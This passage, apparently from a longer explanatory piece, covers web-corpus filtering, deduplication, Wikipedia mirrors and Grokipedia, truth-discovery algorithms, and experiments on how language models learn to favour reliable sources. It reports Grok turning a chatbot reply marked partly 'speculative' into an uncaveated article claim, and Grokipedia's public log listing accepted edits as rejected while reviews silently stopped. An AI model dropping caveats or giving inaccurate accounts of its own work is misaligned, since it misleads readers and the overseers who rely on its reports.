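One of those routes is filtering. Most of a raw web crawl is junk, and a developer cannot read billions of pages to find the rest. A common solution is to train a small program, called a classifier, on examples of good and ordinary text, then use it to score everything else.

To filter web pages for GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by users of the forum site Reddit as examples of good text, and the unfiltered crawl as examples of ordinary text. It scored each page between 0 and 1, then kept or dropped it by a random draw that favored higher scores. Under the published formula, a page with score s survives with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.3% for 0.1. The random draw let some unusual pages through, but few that looked nothing like the good examples.

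Meta used Wikipedia in two ways to filter web pages for LLaMA. One filter measured how predictable each page was to a simple word-sequence model trained on Wikipedia, and treated less predictable text as low quality. The other was a classifier trained to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and Meta discarded pages that did not resemble the cited ones. More recent developers have tried other examples of good text. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compares filtering methods, produced better models by using answers written for chatbots and plain-language explanations from Reddit as its examples.

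These filters select text by its vocabulary and phrasing. An article from the captured Croatian Wikipedia would pass a filter trained on Croatian encyclopedia text because it uses an encyclopedic style. A correct answer in a badly punctuated forum post might fail.

A filter that learns from Wikipedia's references may also pick up their political slant. In a 2024 paper summarised by Clayoquot and Bayer, Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza scored English Wikipedia's news sources from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average citation scored −0.5, and the lean remained after they allowed for the outlets' ratings for factual reliability. The scores are based on which Facebook users share an outlet's links, so they are a rough guide to what it prints. *The Guardian* supplies more than half of the "very liberal" citations, perhaps partly because it is free to read. It is uncertain how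 much of this lean a classifier would pick up, because it is given an article's words but not the newspaper's name.

### Mirrors and old versions

Mirrors have republished Wikipedia's articles almost since it began. Some update regularly, while others copied Wikipedia once, added advertising and never updated the text. One of these old copies may still carry the 2006 version of the homeopathy article, and a crawler that visits it in 2025 will record it as a page from 2025.

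Johnson and Lescak note that OpenAI left Wikipedia out of the Reddit-recommended pages it used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the text was already in other datasets. But excluding Wikipedia's own address leaves mirrors in place, and filters that favor text resembling Wikipedia will score those mirrors highly.

Suppose a corpus contains the current homeopathy article with a weight of six and ten mirrors of the 2006 version with a weight of one each. The model is trained on the old wording ten times and the new wording six, though nobody decided to prefer the old version. The copies also look like ten separate sources, which matters a great deal for any learner that judges claims by how many sources agree. The 0.19% figure for Wikipedia's share of a web corpus counts only text from Wikipedia itself, not from mirrors.

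### How duplicate removal works

Developers try to delete copies, mainly because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models reproduce passages word for word. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a cleaned web crawl from Google (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021).

The simplest way to remove duplicate pages is to compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each page and keep one page per fingerprint. This catches only exact copies, because a mirror that adds a menu or a copyright line changes the fingerprint. A more thorough method looks for any run of, for example, 50 tokens that occurs twice and cuts the repeat. Applied to two versions of an article, it can remove the long passages they share and leave the short stretches around each edit, where editors disagreed.

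Near-duplicate removal aims at copies that differ slightly. FineWeb, a large open web corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, used a widespread method known as MinHash:

1. The program breaks each page into every run of five consecutive words. The runs overlap, so a 15-word sentence has 11 of them.
2. The overlap score of two pages is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. Identical pages score 1.
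3. Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take too long, so the program reduces each page to 112 numbers. It computes each one by scrambling the runs into numbers in a fixed way and keeping the smallest. The chance that two pages get the same smallest number equals their overlap score.
4. It sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. If two pages agree on all eight numbers in any group, it treats them as duplicates and keeps one.

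Two pages with overlap score J match with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% when J is 0.75 and nearly 100% when J is 0.95.

Now take two versions of one sentence:

- Homeopathy is a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine that a German physician devised in 1796.
- Homeopathy is a disputed system of alternative medicine that a German physician devised in 1796.

Each version has 15 words and therefore 11 five-word runs. The versions differ only in the fourth word, which appears in four of those runs, so they share the other seven. Together they have 11 + 11 − 7 = 15 different runs, which gives an overlap score of 7/15, or 0.47. If two whole pages had this score, the program would match them only about 3% of the time, so both would usually stay in the corpus.

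In a full article, the same edit has the opposite result. A page of 1,000 words has 996 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle affects five of them. The score is 991/1,001, or 0.99, so the program deletes one of the two pages without comparing their quality. Whether the corpus describes homeopathy as pseudoscientific or disputed can depend on which file the program processed first.

Copies stay in the corpus when they have accumulated enough edits. Changing 29 scattered words on that 1,000-word page lowers the score to just below 0.75, and each further edit makes a match less likely. Articles on contested subjects change much more than that in a few years. The mirrors most likely to remain are therefore those that have the oldest text, quote only part of an article, or surround it with other material. Translations always remain because they share almost no runs of words with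 the original.

The number of copies in a corpus also depends on how widely duplicates are searched for. FineWeb removed duplicates within each web crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on text deduplicated across all the crawls did no better. An unchanged mirror can therefore enter such a corpus once for every crawl that found it. The Common Pile searched for duplicates across all its sources, and Clayoquot and Bayer presume that this removed wikis from its web pages. If so, the Common Pile has fewer stray copies than most corpora, though heavily edited copies could remain.

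### Grokipedia, a rewritten Wikipedia

A derived encyclopedia rewrites or extends another. Grokipedia is by far the most prominent. Elon Musk launched it with 885,279 articles on 27 October 2025, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered biased. According to the European Digital Media Observatory, Musk said on a podcast that he had asked xAI to have its Grok chatbot go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, research the rest of the internet, correct mistakes and add context. By mid-January 2026, Grokipedia had more than six million articles.

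Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia at launch with Wikipedia's text from the same week. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia subsidiary, but did this research independently.) Grokipedia labelled 496,058 articles, 56% of the total, as adapted from Wikipedia in a notice at the foot of the page, which makes it partly a Wikipedia mirror.

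The study measured similarity by cutting each article into overlapping pieces of 250 tokens and using a small model to turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two pieces with the same meaning score close to 1. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 against their Wikipedia counterparts, and articles without it averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were still direct copies. For example, the entry on an Indian power station repeats Wikipedia's text word for word, including the typo "Commissioned on 1996".

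Grok rewrote biographies and articles on politics, history and religion much more than articles on technology, biology and sport, which mostly stayed close to Wikipedia. Articles on subjects in Wikipedia's own list of controversial topics had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles, and 93% of the articles on controversial topics lacked the notice. So the copies that differ enough to get through duplicate removal are concentrated on the subjects where Wikipedia's editors disagree most. Wikipedia's best-rated articles were also more likely to be rewritten. Triedman and Mantzarlis caution that their measure can miss small changes of wording that reverse a passage's meaning, so the figures probably understate how much the framing changed.

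*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes newer versions of Grokipedia as relying less directly on Wikipedia's text. It also summarises a comparison by Mohammadi and Yasseri, which found that about a third of entries closely resemble Wikipedia's and the rest are substantially rewritten.

### Sources and errors in the rewritten articles

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked Grokipedia's citations against Wikipedia editors' list of source ratings. Sources rated generally reliable made up 7.7% of citations on Grokipedia and 12.7% on Wikipedia, while those rated generally unreliable made up 5.4% on Grokipedia and 2.9% on Wikipedia. Most citations on both sites go to sources that the list doesn't cover. Of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, 21.7% cite at least one blacklisted source. Across the whole site, Grokipedia has 42 citations to the neo-Nazi forum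 Stormfront, while Wikipedia has none.

Someone who distrusts Wikipedia's list will not accept this as evidence, since Musk started Grokipedia partly to avoid that list. But a separate set of scores, combining ratings from several outside groups, gave a similar result. By that measure, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's went to sources in the upper part of the scale.

In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the kinds of institution that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite. They took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles and had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories. Wikipedia's share of academic sources was 2.7 times Grokipedia's, and Grokipedia's share of user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. The academic gap was widest in history and society, where academic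 work made up 36% of the average article's citations on Wikipedia and 14% on Grokipedia. Sources differed most between the two versions of articles such as *The Holocaust* and least for articles such as *Switzerland*.

This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. The results probably differ because the studies counted sources differently. Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, and these citations don't count as academic when sources are classified by website. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the books themselves. They also studied a later version of Grokipedia and only famous subjects, so part of the difference may be real.

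Whether an encyclopedia's claims are true is a separate question from how good its sources are. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which a language model writes encyclopedia articles from what it has memorised, reports that 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims were true and 1.8% were false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for its own articles. About a fifth of Grokipedia's claims fell into neither group. These results call for some caution because the project was evaluating a rival, but the false rate is lower than Grokipedia's reputation would suggest.

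Averages like these hide some very bad articles. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography of him (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). Wikipedia's 700-word article had none. Only seven of the 32 errors looked like pure invention. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name, describing one man who had managed the Chicago White Sox and won a Pulitzer Prize. *LLMpedia* documents similar errors, including an entry that blended three people into one. The paper interprets these mix-ups, and a fragment of the software's internal search commands left in a published article, as signs that Grok writes from web pages it has just looked up as well as from memory.

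The passages Grokipedia adds to Wikipedia's text are often the weak part. PolitiFact reviewed such passages and found that they lacked citations, had citations that did not support them, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, describes Grokipedia's entry on vaccines and autism as giving prominence to discredited researchers whose papers journals have retracted. Early Wikipedia treated fringe claims in a similar way. Still, Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because Grok finds obscure details that human editors miss and sometimes adds balance to an article that needs it.

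Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations between users of the social network X and Musk's chatbot Grok. One supports a claim in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. A user had asked Grok to dig up some dirt, and Grok ended its reply by saying that some of it was solid and "some speculative". The article repeats the claim without that caveat. Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations go to Wikimedia sites, even though those sites supplied much of its text. Readers who check the footnotes would therefore rarely learn that a claim came from Wikipedia.

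### The halt of 2026, and Grokipedia in chatbots' answers

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can submit suggestions for Grok to accept or reject. Grok at first decided within minutes, but DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found that the reviews stopped around 24 April 2026. They examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months. One suggestion still waiting was to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June.

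To check whether Grok was still changing articles unseen while the queue was frozen, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. The text of every page was unchanged. The site's public log was also unreliable. After what looks like a mass rewrite on 14 March, it listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, although the articles still contained the changes. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. A crawler that visited in July or August would therefore have collected April's text under a later date, as happens with abandoned mirrors.

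Chatbots use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found that AI systems had cited it roughly 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million citations, roughly 70 times as many. Columbia Journalism Review also reports that ChatGPT can give information from Grokipedia in response to a simple question.

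These citations come from pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering, so they are evidence about text in context, not training. xAI has not published what Grok's training corpus contains, and most other leading developers also keep theirs private. But Grokipedia is open to crawlers, reads like an encyclopedia, and differs enough from Wikipedia on contested subjects to look like an independent work. Unless a developer excludes it by name or labels its pages with their source, ordinary filtering would probably let much of it into the training data.

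## Inferring reliability from agreement, and why copies mislead

An ordinary training corpus contains no record of how often each source is right. Statisticians can still estimate this from how often the sources agree, if the sources answer many of the same questions. Computer scientists call these methods truth discovery. The methods provide a standard of comparison for a language model's trust, but they do not describe how the model works, because next-word training keeps no list of sources and computes no reliability scores. Experiments can test whether this training leads to similar results, and *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did not change their answers more for more reliable sources.

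### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The problem first came up in medicine, where several doctors may record different findings for the same patient and nobody knows which is correct. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, apply the model to anaesthetists who rate patients' health. The model has three sets of unknowns: how common each category is, which category each patient belongs to, and how likely each doctor is to confuse one category with another. Better guesses about the patients' categories improve the estimates of the doctors' error rates, and vice versa, so the algorithm alternates between the two.

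Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the same loop in later methods for web data:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and provisionally treat the answer with the highest total as true.
3. Score each source by how often it gives those answers.
4. Turn the scores into new weights and go back to step 2, until the results stop changing.

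Many versions, including Dawid and Skene's, use a probability for each answer in place of a single winner.

Step 4 needs a rule for turning accuracy into weight. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely at the outset, and a source that is right with probability p. If the source gives A, it does so with probability p when A is true and 1 − p when B is true, so its answer multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p). If the sources make their mistakes independently, we can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

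log [P(A)/P(B)] = Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over the sources for A − Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over the sources for B

The right weight for a source is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds of being correct. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. With natural logarithms, the weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9, 1.39 for 0.8, 0.41 for 0.6 and zero for a source that guesses. A source that is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, because its choice of one answer is evidence for the other.

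The survey illustrates the loop with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source X | Source Y | Source Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
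| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

A majority vote wrongly chooses Kenya as Obama's birthplace and ties on Gandhi's. On the five questions with a majority, X agrees with it twice, and Y and Z four times each, so their estimated accuracies are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. If Hawaii and Kenya are the only options for Obama, Hawaii now wins with Y's weight of 1.39, against 0.98 for Kenya (1.39 from Z minus 0.41 from X). In the next round, Y agrees with the chosen answers on all five questions, and its weight breaks the tie on Gandhi in favor of Porbandar, which is correct.

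Five out of five would give Y an infinite weight, which is unjustified after so few questions. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting each rater with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings per category, 60% of them correct.

### Six copies of one page

Suppose an encyclopedia with an accuracy of 0.9 dates a bridge to 1931, a web page with an accuracy of 0.6 dates it to 1932, and one of them is right. Five other sites have copied the web page, so six pages give the date as 1932. The encyclopedia multiplies the odds of 1931 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each page counted as a separate source divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

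| How the six versions count | Odds of 1931 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| As six independent sources | 9/1.5⁶ = 0.79 | 0.44 |
| As one source | 9/1.5 = 6 | 0.86 |

Six independent pages would outweigh the encyclopedia, although five would not. But the copies would have repeated whatever date the original gave, so they add no evidence about the bridge. Old mirrors of Wikipedia can cause the same miscount in a training corpus, and so can news reports. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

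Copying also distorts the accuracy scores, so one group of copies can affect the answers to many questions. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only one source is right about everyone. Two others copied a third and added some errors of their own, and the three together outvote the correct source on three of the five people. A loop that ignores the copying then ranks the copied source and one of its copies as the most accurate, and gives them more weight in the next round.

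*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) shows the effect of copying in real data. The researchers collected flight times and gates from 38 websites in December 2011 and treated the airlines' own sites as correct. The most common value was right 86.4% of the time, which rose to 92.7% when they kept only one site from each group that shared data. One such group, of four sites, had an accuracy of 53%. Of 14 methods that weighted sources but ignored copying, 11 did worse than a plain majority vote, and the worst was right only 71% of the time. All 14 beat the vote once the researchers supplied the sources' measured accuracies, because copying had distorted the methods' own estimates of accuracy.

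### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Two careful sources will often agree because they are both right. They are much less likely to make the same mistake independently, since most questions have one true answer and many possible false ones. Shared mistakes are therefore much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. For example, Grokipedia shares a typo with Wikipedia's article on an Indian power station.

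Dong and colleagues calculate how strongly agreement between two sources suggests that one copies the other. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source. Two independent sources give the same false answer with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. If one copies the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 400 times as high. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 400, while each shared truth multiplies them by only 1.2 and each disagreement divides them by five.

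Suppose the prior probability of copying is 20%. If two sources agree on ten answers and all ten are true, the probability of copying rises to 61%. If nine are true and one is false, it rises to 99.8%.

Because nobody knows in advance which answers are false, the program has to check for copying while it works out the answers. In each round, it estimates the true answers, the accuracy of each source and the probability that each pair of sources is linked. It has to check for copying from the first round, because otherwise a source with many copies wins the early votes and its mistakes look like shared truths. To work out who copied whom, the program compares the accuracy of the entries two sources share with each source's overall accuracy. The source whose overall accuracy differs more from that of the shared entries is more likely to be the copier.

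A suspected copy still gets part of a vote, because copiers sometimes check or add things themselves. In the bridge example, if the program gives each pair of the six pages a 100% chance of being linked and uses a copying rate of 80%, the first page counts as 1 vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25 votes. The probability of 1931 is then 0.84. If the program gives each pair only a 40% chance of being linked, the six pages count as 2.8 votes and the probability of 1931 is 0.74, which is still enough to reverse the result.

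With this method, the program got all five computer scientists right. Dong and colleagues also tried it on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores. On 100 books that they checked against the covers, voting got 71% right, weighting by accuracy alone got 79%, discounting copies alone got 83%, and doing both got 87%. The bookstores that others copied most were often large but not especially accurate. A vote among only the ten most copied bookstores was right for 58% of the books.

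Copy detection can also lower accuracy. On the flight data, it raised accuracy to 94.3%, the best result of any method, but on stock prices and company statistics from 55 financial sites, it was right 89.2% of the time, slightly worse than voting at 90.8%. The program treated numbers very close to the truth as shared mistakes, so it wrongly detected copying between many sites.

### Scoring websites by their facts

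Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the loop to much of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used software to extract 2.8 billion statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. The software introduced far more errors than the pages contained, and a naive score would have counted those errors against the pages. The researchers therefore estimated separately whether a page really made a claim and whether the claim was true. A page's score was the average probability that its claims were true. They scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

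The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links from other pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for factual accuracy. The team also read ten statements from each of 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their statements were trivial, such as that a Hindi film is in Hindi, and none failed because its statements were false. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank score above 0.5, so a ranking based on links would have missed most of them.

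The project did not solve the problem of copies, and its calculations assumed that sources were independent. Comparing every pair of sources is feasible for 877 bookstores, but the paper describes doing so for billions of web sources as an open problem. The best scores came from starting with accuracies estimated using Freebase, a database of facts, which roughly halved the error compared with starting every site at 0.8. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for grading, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.

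### Where agreement is a poor guide

If most sources make the same mistake, the loop can fail even when nobody has copied anything. Suppose we swap the true and false answers to every yes-or-no question and change each source's accuracy from p to 1 − p. The observed answers are exactly as probable as before, so agreement alone can't show which version is right. The method has to assume that sources are right more often than not. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labelling training data with many imperfect rules, gives an error bound that requires the average accuracy to be above one half.

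Random errors are less of a problem. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case where most raters are spammers, and Dawid and Skene's method finds the right answers while a majority vote fails. But of 20 mistakes examined from the best method on the flight data, seven were cases where more than half the websites gave the same wrong value. Reweighting is unlikely to fix these without outside information.

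Errors can also coincide because sources learned from the same material. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Websites that rely on one mistaken newspaper report would have the same problem, even if every author wrote an original article.

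Most of these methods also give each source a single accuracy score, which can be misleading on particular subjects. An encyclopedia that is right 80% of the time overall, but only 64% on border disputes, gets a weight of 1.39 on every question. On a border dispute, it would therefore outweigh a specialist site that is right 75% of the time and has a weight of 1.10, although the encyclopedia's weight there should be only 0.58. Separate scores for each subject would correct this, but they leave fewer claims for estimating each one. In Li, Dong and colleagues' tests, separate scores for each type of data improved the results on stocks by up to two percentage points and made them slightly worse on flights.

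A good general record also makes an isolated falsehood harder to catch. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of sources that colluded to plant a false value among 25 others. When the lead source was right about everything else and the rest copied 80% of its other entries, four colluders could plant one falsehood, but planting five falsehoods took more than 700 colluders. By the same reasoning, a single distorted article in an otherwise sound encyclopedia is harder to catch than a site full of errors.

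Some questions have no single settled answer. Fang (2017), in *SmartMTD*, notes that truth-discovery methods generally assume each question has one true value, though it may have several. Obama was born in Honolulu and also in Hawaii, and a method that treats these as rival answers will lower a correct source's score. Nearly half of the conflicts in the stock data arose because sites used the same term for different things, such as a dividend per quarter or per year. Questions such as who owns the Liancourt Rocks are harder still, because sources disagree even when they use terms in the same way. The loop would choose the country whose claim had more weight and lower the score of every source that favoured the other. An article that described both claims, following Wikipedia's neutrality rule, would add weight to neither.

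## How training leads a model to favour some sources

Next-word training can make a model learn claims from one source more readily than from another, even though it computes no reliability scores. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old. The researchers invented the sources, and often the facts too, so that the models' earlier training could not determine the results.

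### Two invented news outlets

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unattributed description that matched one outlet's version, so the model could learn which outlet these descriptions usually supported. For the other 20, the model saw only the two conflicting descriptions, and the researchers then asked it what those chatbots did.

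| How often the unattributed text matched TechNews | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. The model had learned which outlet to follow, and it followed that outlet even on chatbots for which it had no other evidence. The last row shows 60% instead of the expected 50%, which may be noise, since each run tested only 20 chatbots.

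The experiment doesn't show whether the model's trust was calibrated. If TechNews is right 75% of the time, the best single answer is always the one from TechNews, so a model that gave TechNews's claims a probability of 0.75 would answer the same way as one that gave them 0.99. The task was also easy, because the model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues ran early tests in which the model had to behave as the more reliable outlet described, but the results were inconclusive.

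### Random tags in place of source names

A harder test is whether a source's record affects how a model learns from that source's later claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They took the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most readers on Wikipedia and replaced each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz".

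Short documents called definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here xyz is the alias and qwerty is a tag that stands in for a source's name. Both are random strings. Other documents contained questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did (queen). Each person had six questions, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers gave most dates only to the decade or century, because an exact birthday would identify someone without any definition.

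Training had two stages:

| Stage | Group | People | Definition | Questions and answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag | 1,000 | Names the right person | Yes |
| 1 | Unreliable tag | 1,000 | Names the wrong person | Yes |
| 1 | No definition | 400 | None | Yes |
| 1 | Real names kept | 400 | None | Yes |
| 2 | Reliable tag | 320 | Names the right person | No |
| 2 | Unreliable tag | 320 | Names the right person | No |
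| 2 | New tag | 320 | Names the right person | No |
| Test only | Alias never seen | 240 | None | No |

In the first stage, a definition under the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while answers elsewhere place abc in the United Kingdom. The model could learn that the tag was unreliable only from such contradictions. The second stage contained only definitions of new people, all of them correct whichever tag they carried.

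After the first stage, definitions under the reliable tag helped the model answer questions it had not seen. Definitions under the unreliable tag made its answers slightly worse than having no definition, so it had not discarded them completely. After the second stage, the model gave better answers about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. This difference came from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage, as nothing in the second stage rewarded it.

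Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and engineers usually need a purpose-built algorithm to produce it, but here ordinary next-word training was enough. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant, and they held across 20 runs, each with new random strings and a new division of the people into groups.

The model predicted the wording of definitions equally well under both tags, so it could repeat both kinds. But it drew on one kind more when answering related questions. This is close to a direct measurement of the difference between repeating a definition and trusting it.

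### What changes the size of the effect

In the main experiment, the tags were always right. When the researchers made them less accurate, the gap between the tags shrank. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and absorbed a definition according to whether it fitted the answers. When they were right 95% of the time, the source's general record outweighed the evidence about the particular claim. The model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones.

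The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion weights. This is probably partly because small models have learned too few facts. A model that has never learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. Results for T5, which has a different architecture, were mixed, and its two-stage training showed no visible effect on questions about films and books.

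Two further experiments showed the effect without relying on knowledge from pretraining. In one, a very small model trained from scratch learned which aliases stood for which numbers, and the effect was weak but clear over 50 runs. In the other, an image-recognition network learned from grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of black and white squares as the tag. It did much better on grids defined under the reliable tag when there were at least 50 definitions to learn from. So the effect doesn't depend on language or on anything a model has read about trustworthy sources.

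The order of the name and alias in the definition mattered a great deal. When the alias followed the person's name, the model performed poorly and, in tests that asked who an alias was, showed no preference for either tag. This fits a known weakness of language models called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than on the ordinary questions. Unexpectedly, though, the model did best on definitions under the new tag, which it had not seen before the second stage. The researchers say they are unsure why. When they trained the model on the material from both stages at once, it again did best on definitions under the reliable tag.

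The first stage may have taught the model to discount the bad tag more than it taught it to favour the good one. An unknown source would then start with a fair amount of trust and lose it only after building up a bad record. A new website written like an encyclopedia would benefit from this, but one anomalous result on one test is weak evidence.

### How weights could carry a reputation

During training, each document produces a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust every weight so that the document becomes more probable. Suppose the model takes one small step of size η on a definition. In the simplest form of training, the loss on a related question then changes by about:

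−η × |g_d| × |g_q| × cos θ

Here g_d and g_q are the gradients of the definition and the question, the bars mean their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. If the two gradients point in similar directions, cos θ is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without changing the answer.

The gradient alignment hypothesis is that the first stage brings these directions closer together for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on definitions from the second stage before the model had trained on them. The cosine between the gradients was higher under the reliable tag. The gradients were also longer, so a definition under that tag moved the weights further, as well as in a more useful direction. The squared distance between the gradients was about the same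 for both tags or even larger under the reliable tag, which the researchers attribute to the difference in length.

These measurements don't explain why the gradients line up. Small batches may be one reason. Training software averages the gradients of a batch of documents before each step, and earlier theoretical work had found that small batches nudge a model towards weights for which different documents' gradients agree. In the experiments, the preference for the reliable tag weakened as batches grew, and nearly vanished when a batch held almost the whole data set. But the model's answers also got worse overall, so the preference may have weakened for another reason.

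The other proposal, selective retrieval, concerns what happens when the model answers. The model might store definitions under the two tags in slightly different ways and learn to look up only the reliable kind. It would then store each new definition according to its tag, and use it only if the tag was the reliable one.

If the model retrieved the tag when answering, its internal activity should contain some trace of it. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probe failed and couldn't even tell whether the alias had been defined. It succeeded when the tag came between the alias and the name. The preference appears with the standard order too, so the model probably doesn't work by retrieving a claim's source and then using it to accept or reject the claim. These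 results don't rule out another form of retrieval, in which the model retrieves only from where reliable definitions are stored and gets noise for the others.

If this holds for full-sized models, a source's reputation matters mainly during training. Afterwards, a claim remains in the weights, strongly or weakly, but the model may have no usable record of where it came from. In that case, a chatbot couldn't set aside what it learned from a particular website, even if a user asked it to.

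One possible explanation is that the model learned what the tags mean, roughly "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related account, in which the model infers how reliable a source is because that would explain the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this kind of explanation helpful but doubt that it would have predicted their results. When they used the plain words "is" and "is not" as tags, the model linked aliases to names more strongly under "is". But on questions about attributes such as nationality, it did no better with "is" definitions than with "is not" definitions, so even an explicit denial did not reliably weaken a claim.

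### Formal prose and the majority

Web documents rarely begin with a tag indicating their reliability, but they differ in style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave Llama 2 7B contradictory biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each biography stated a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study and an employer. For one comparison, a person had five biographies in newspaper style and five in the style of a novel, with different facts in each set. The researchers then used short, plain sentences to test which set of facts the model assigned a higher probability.

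| Comparison | Share of tests in which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspapers against novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports against novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
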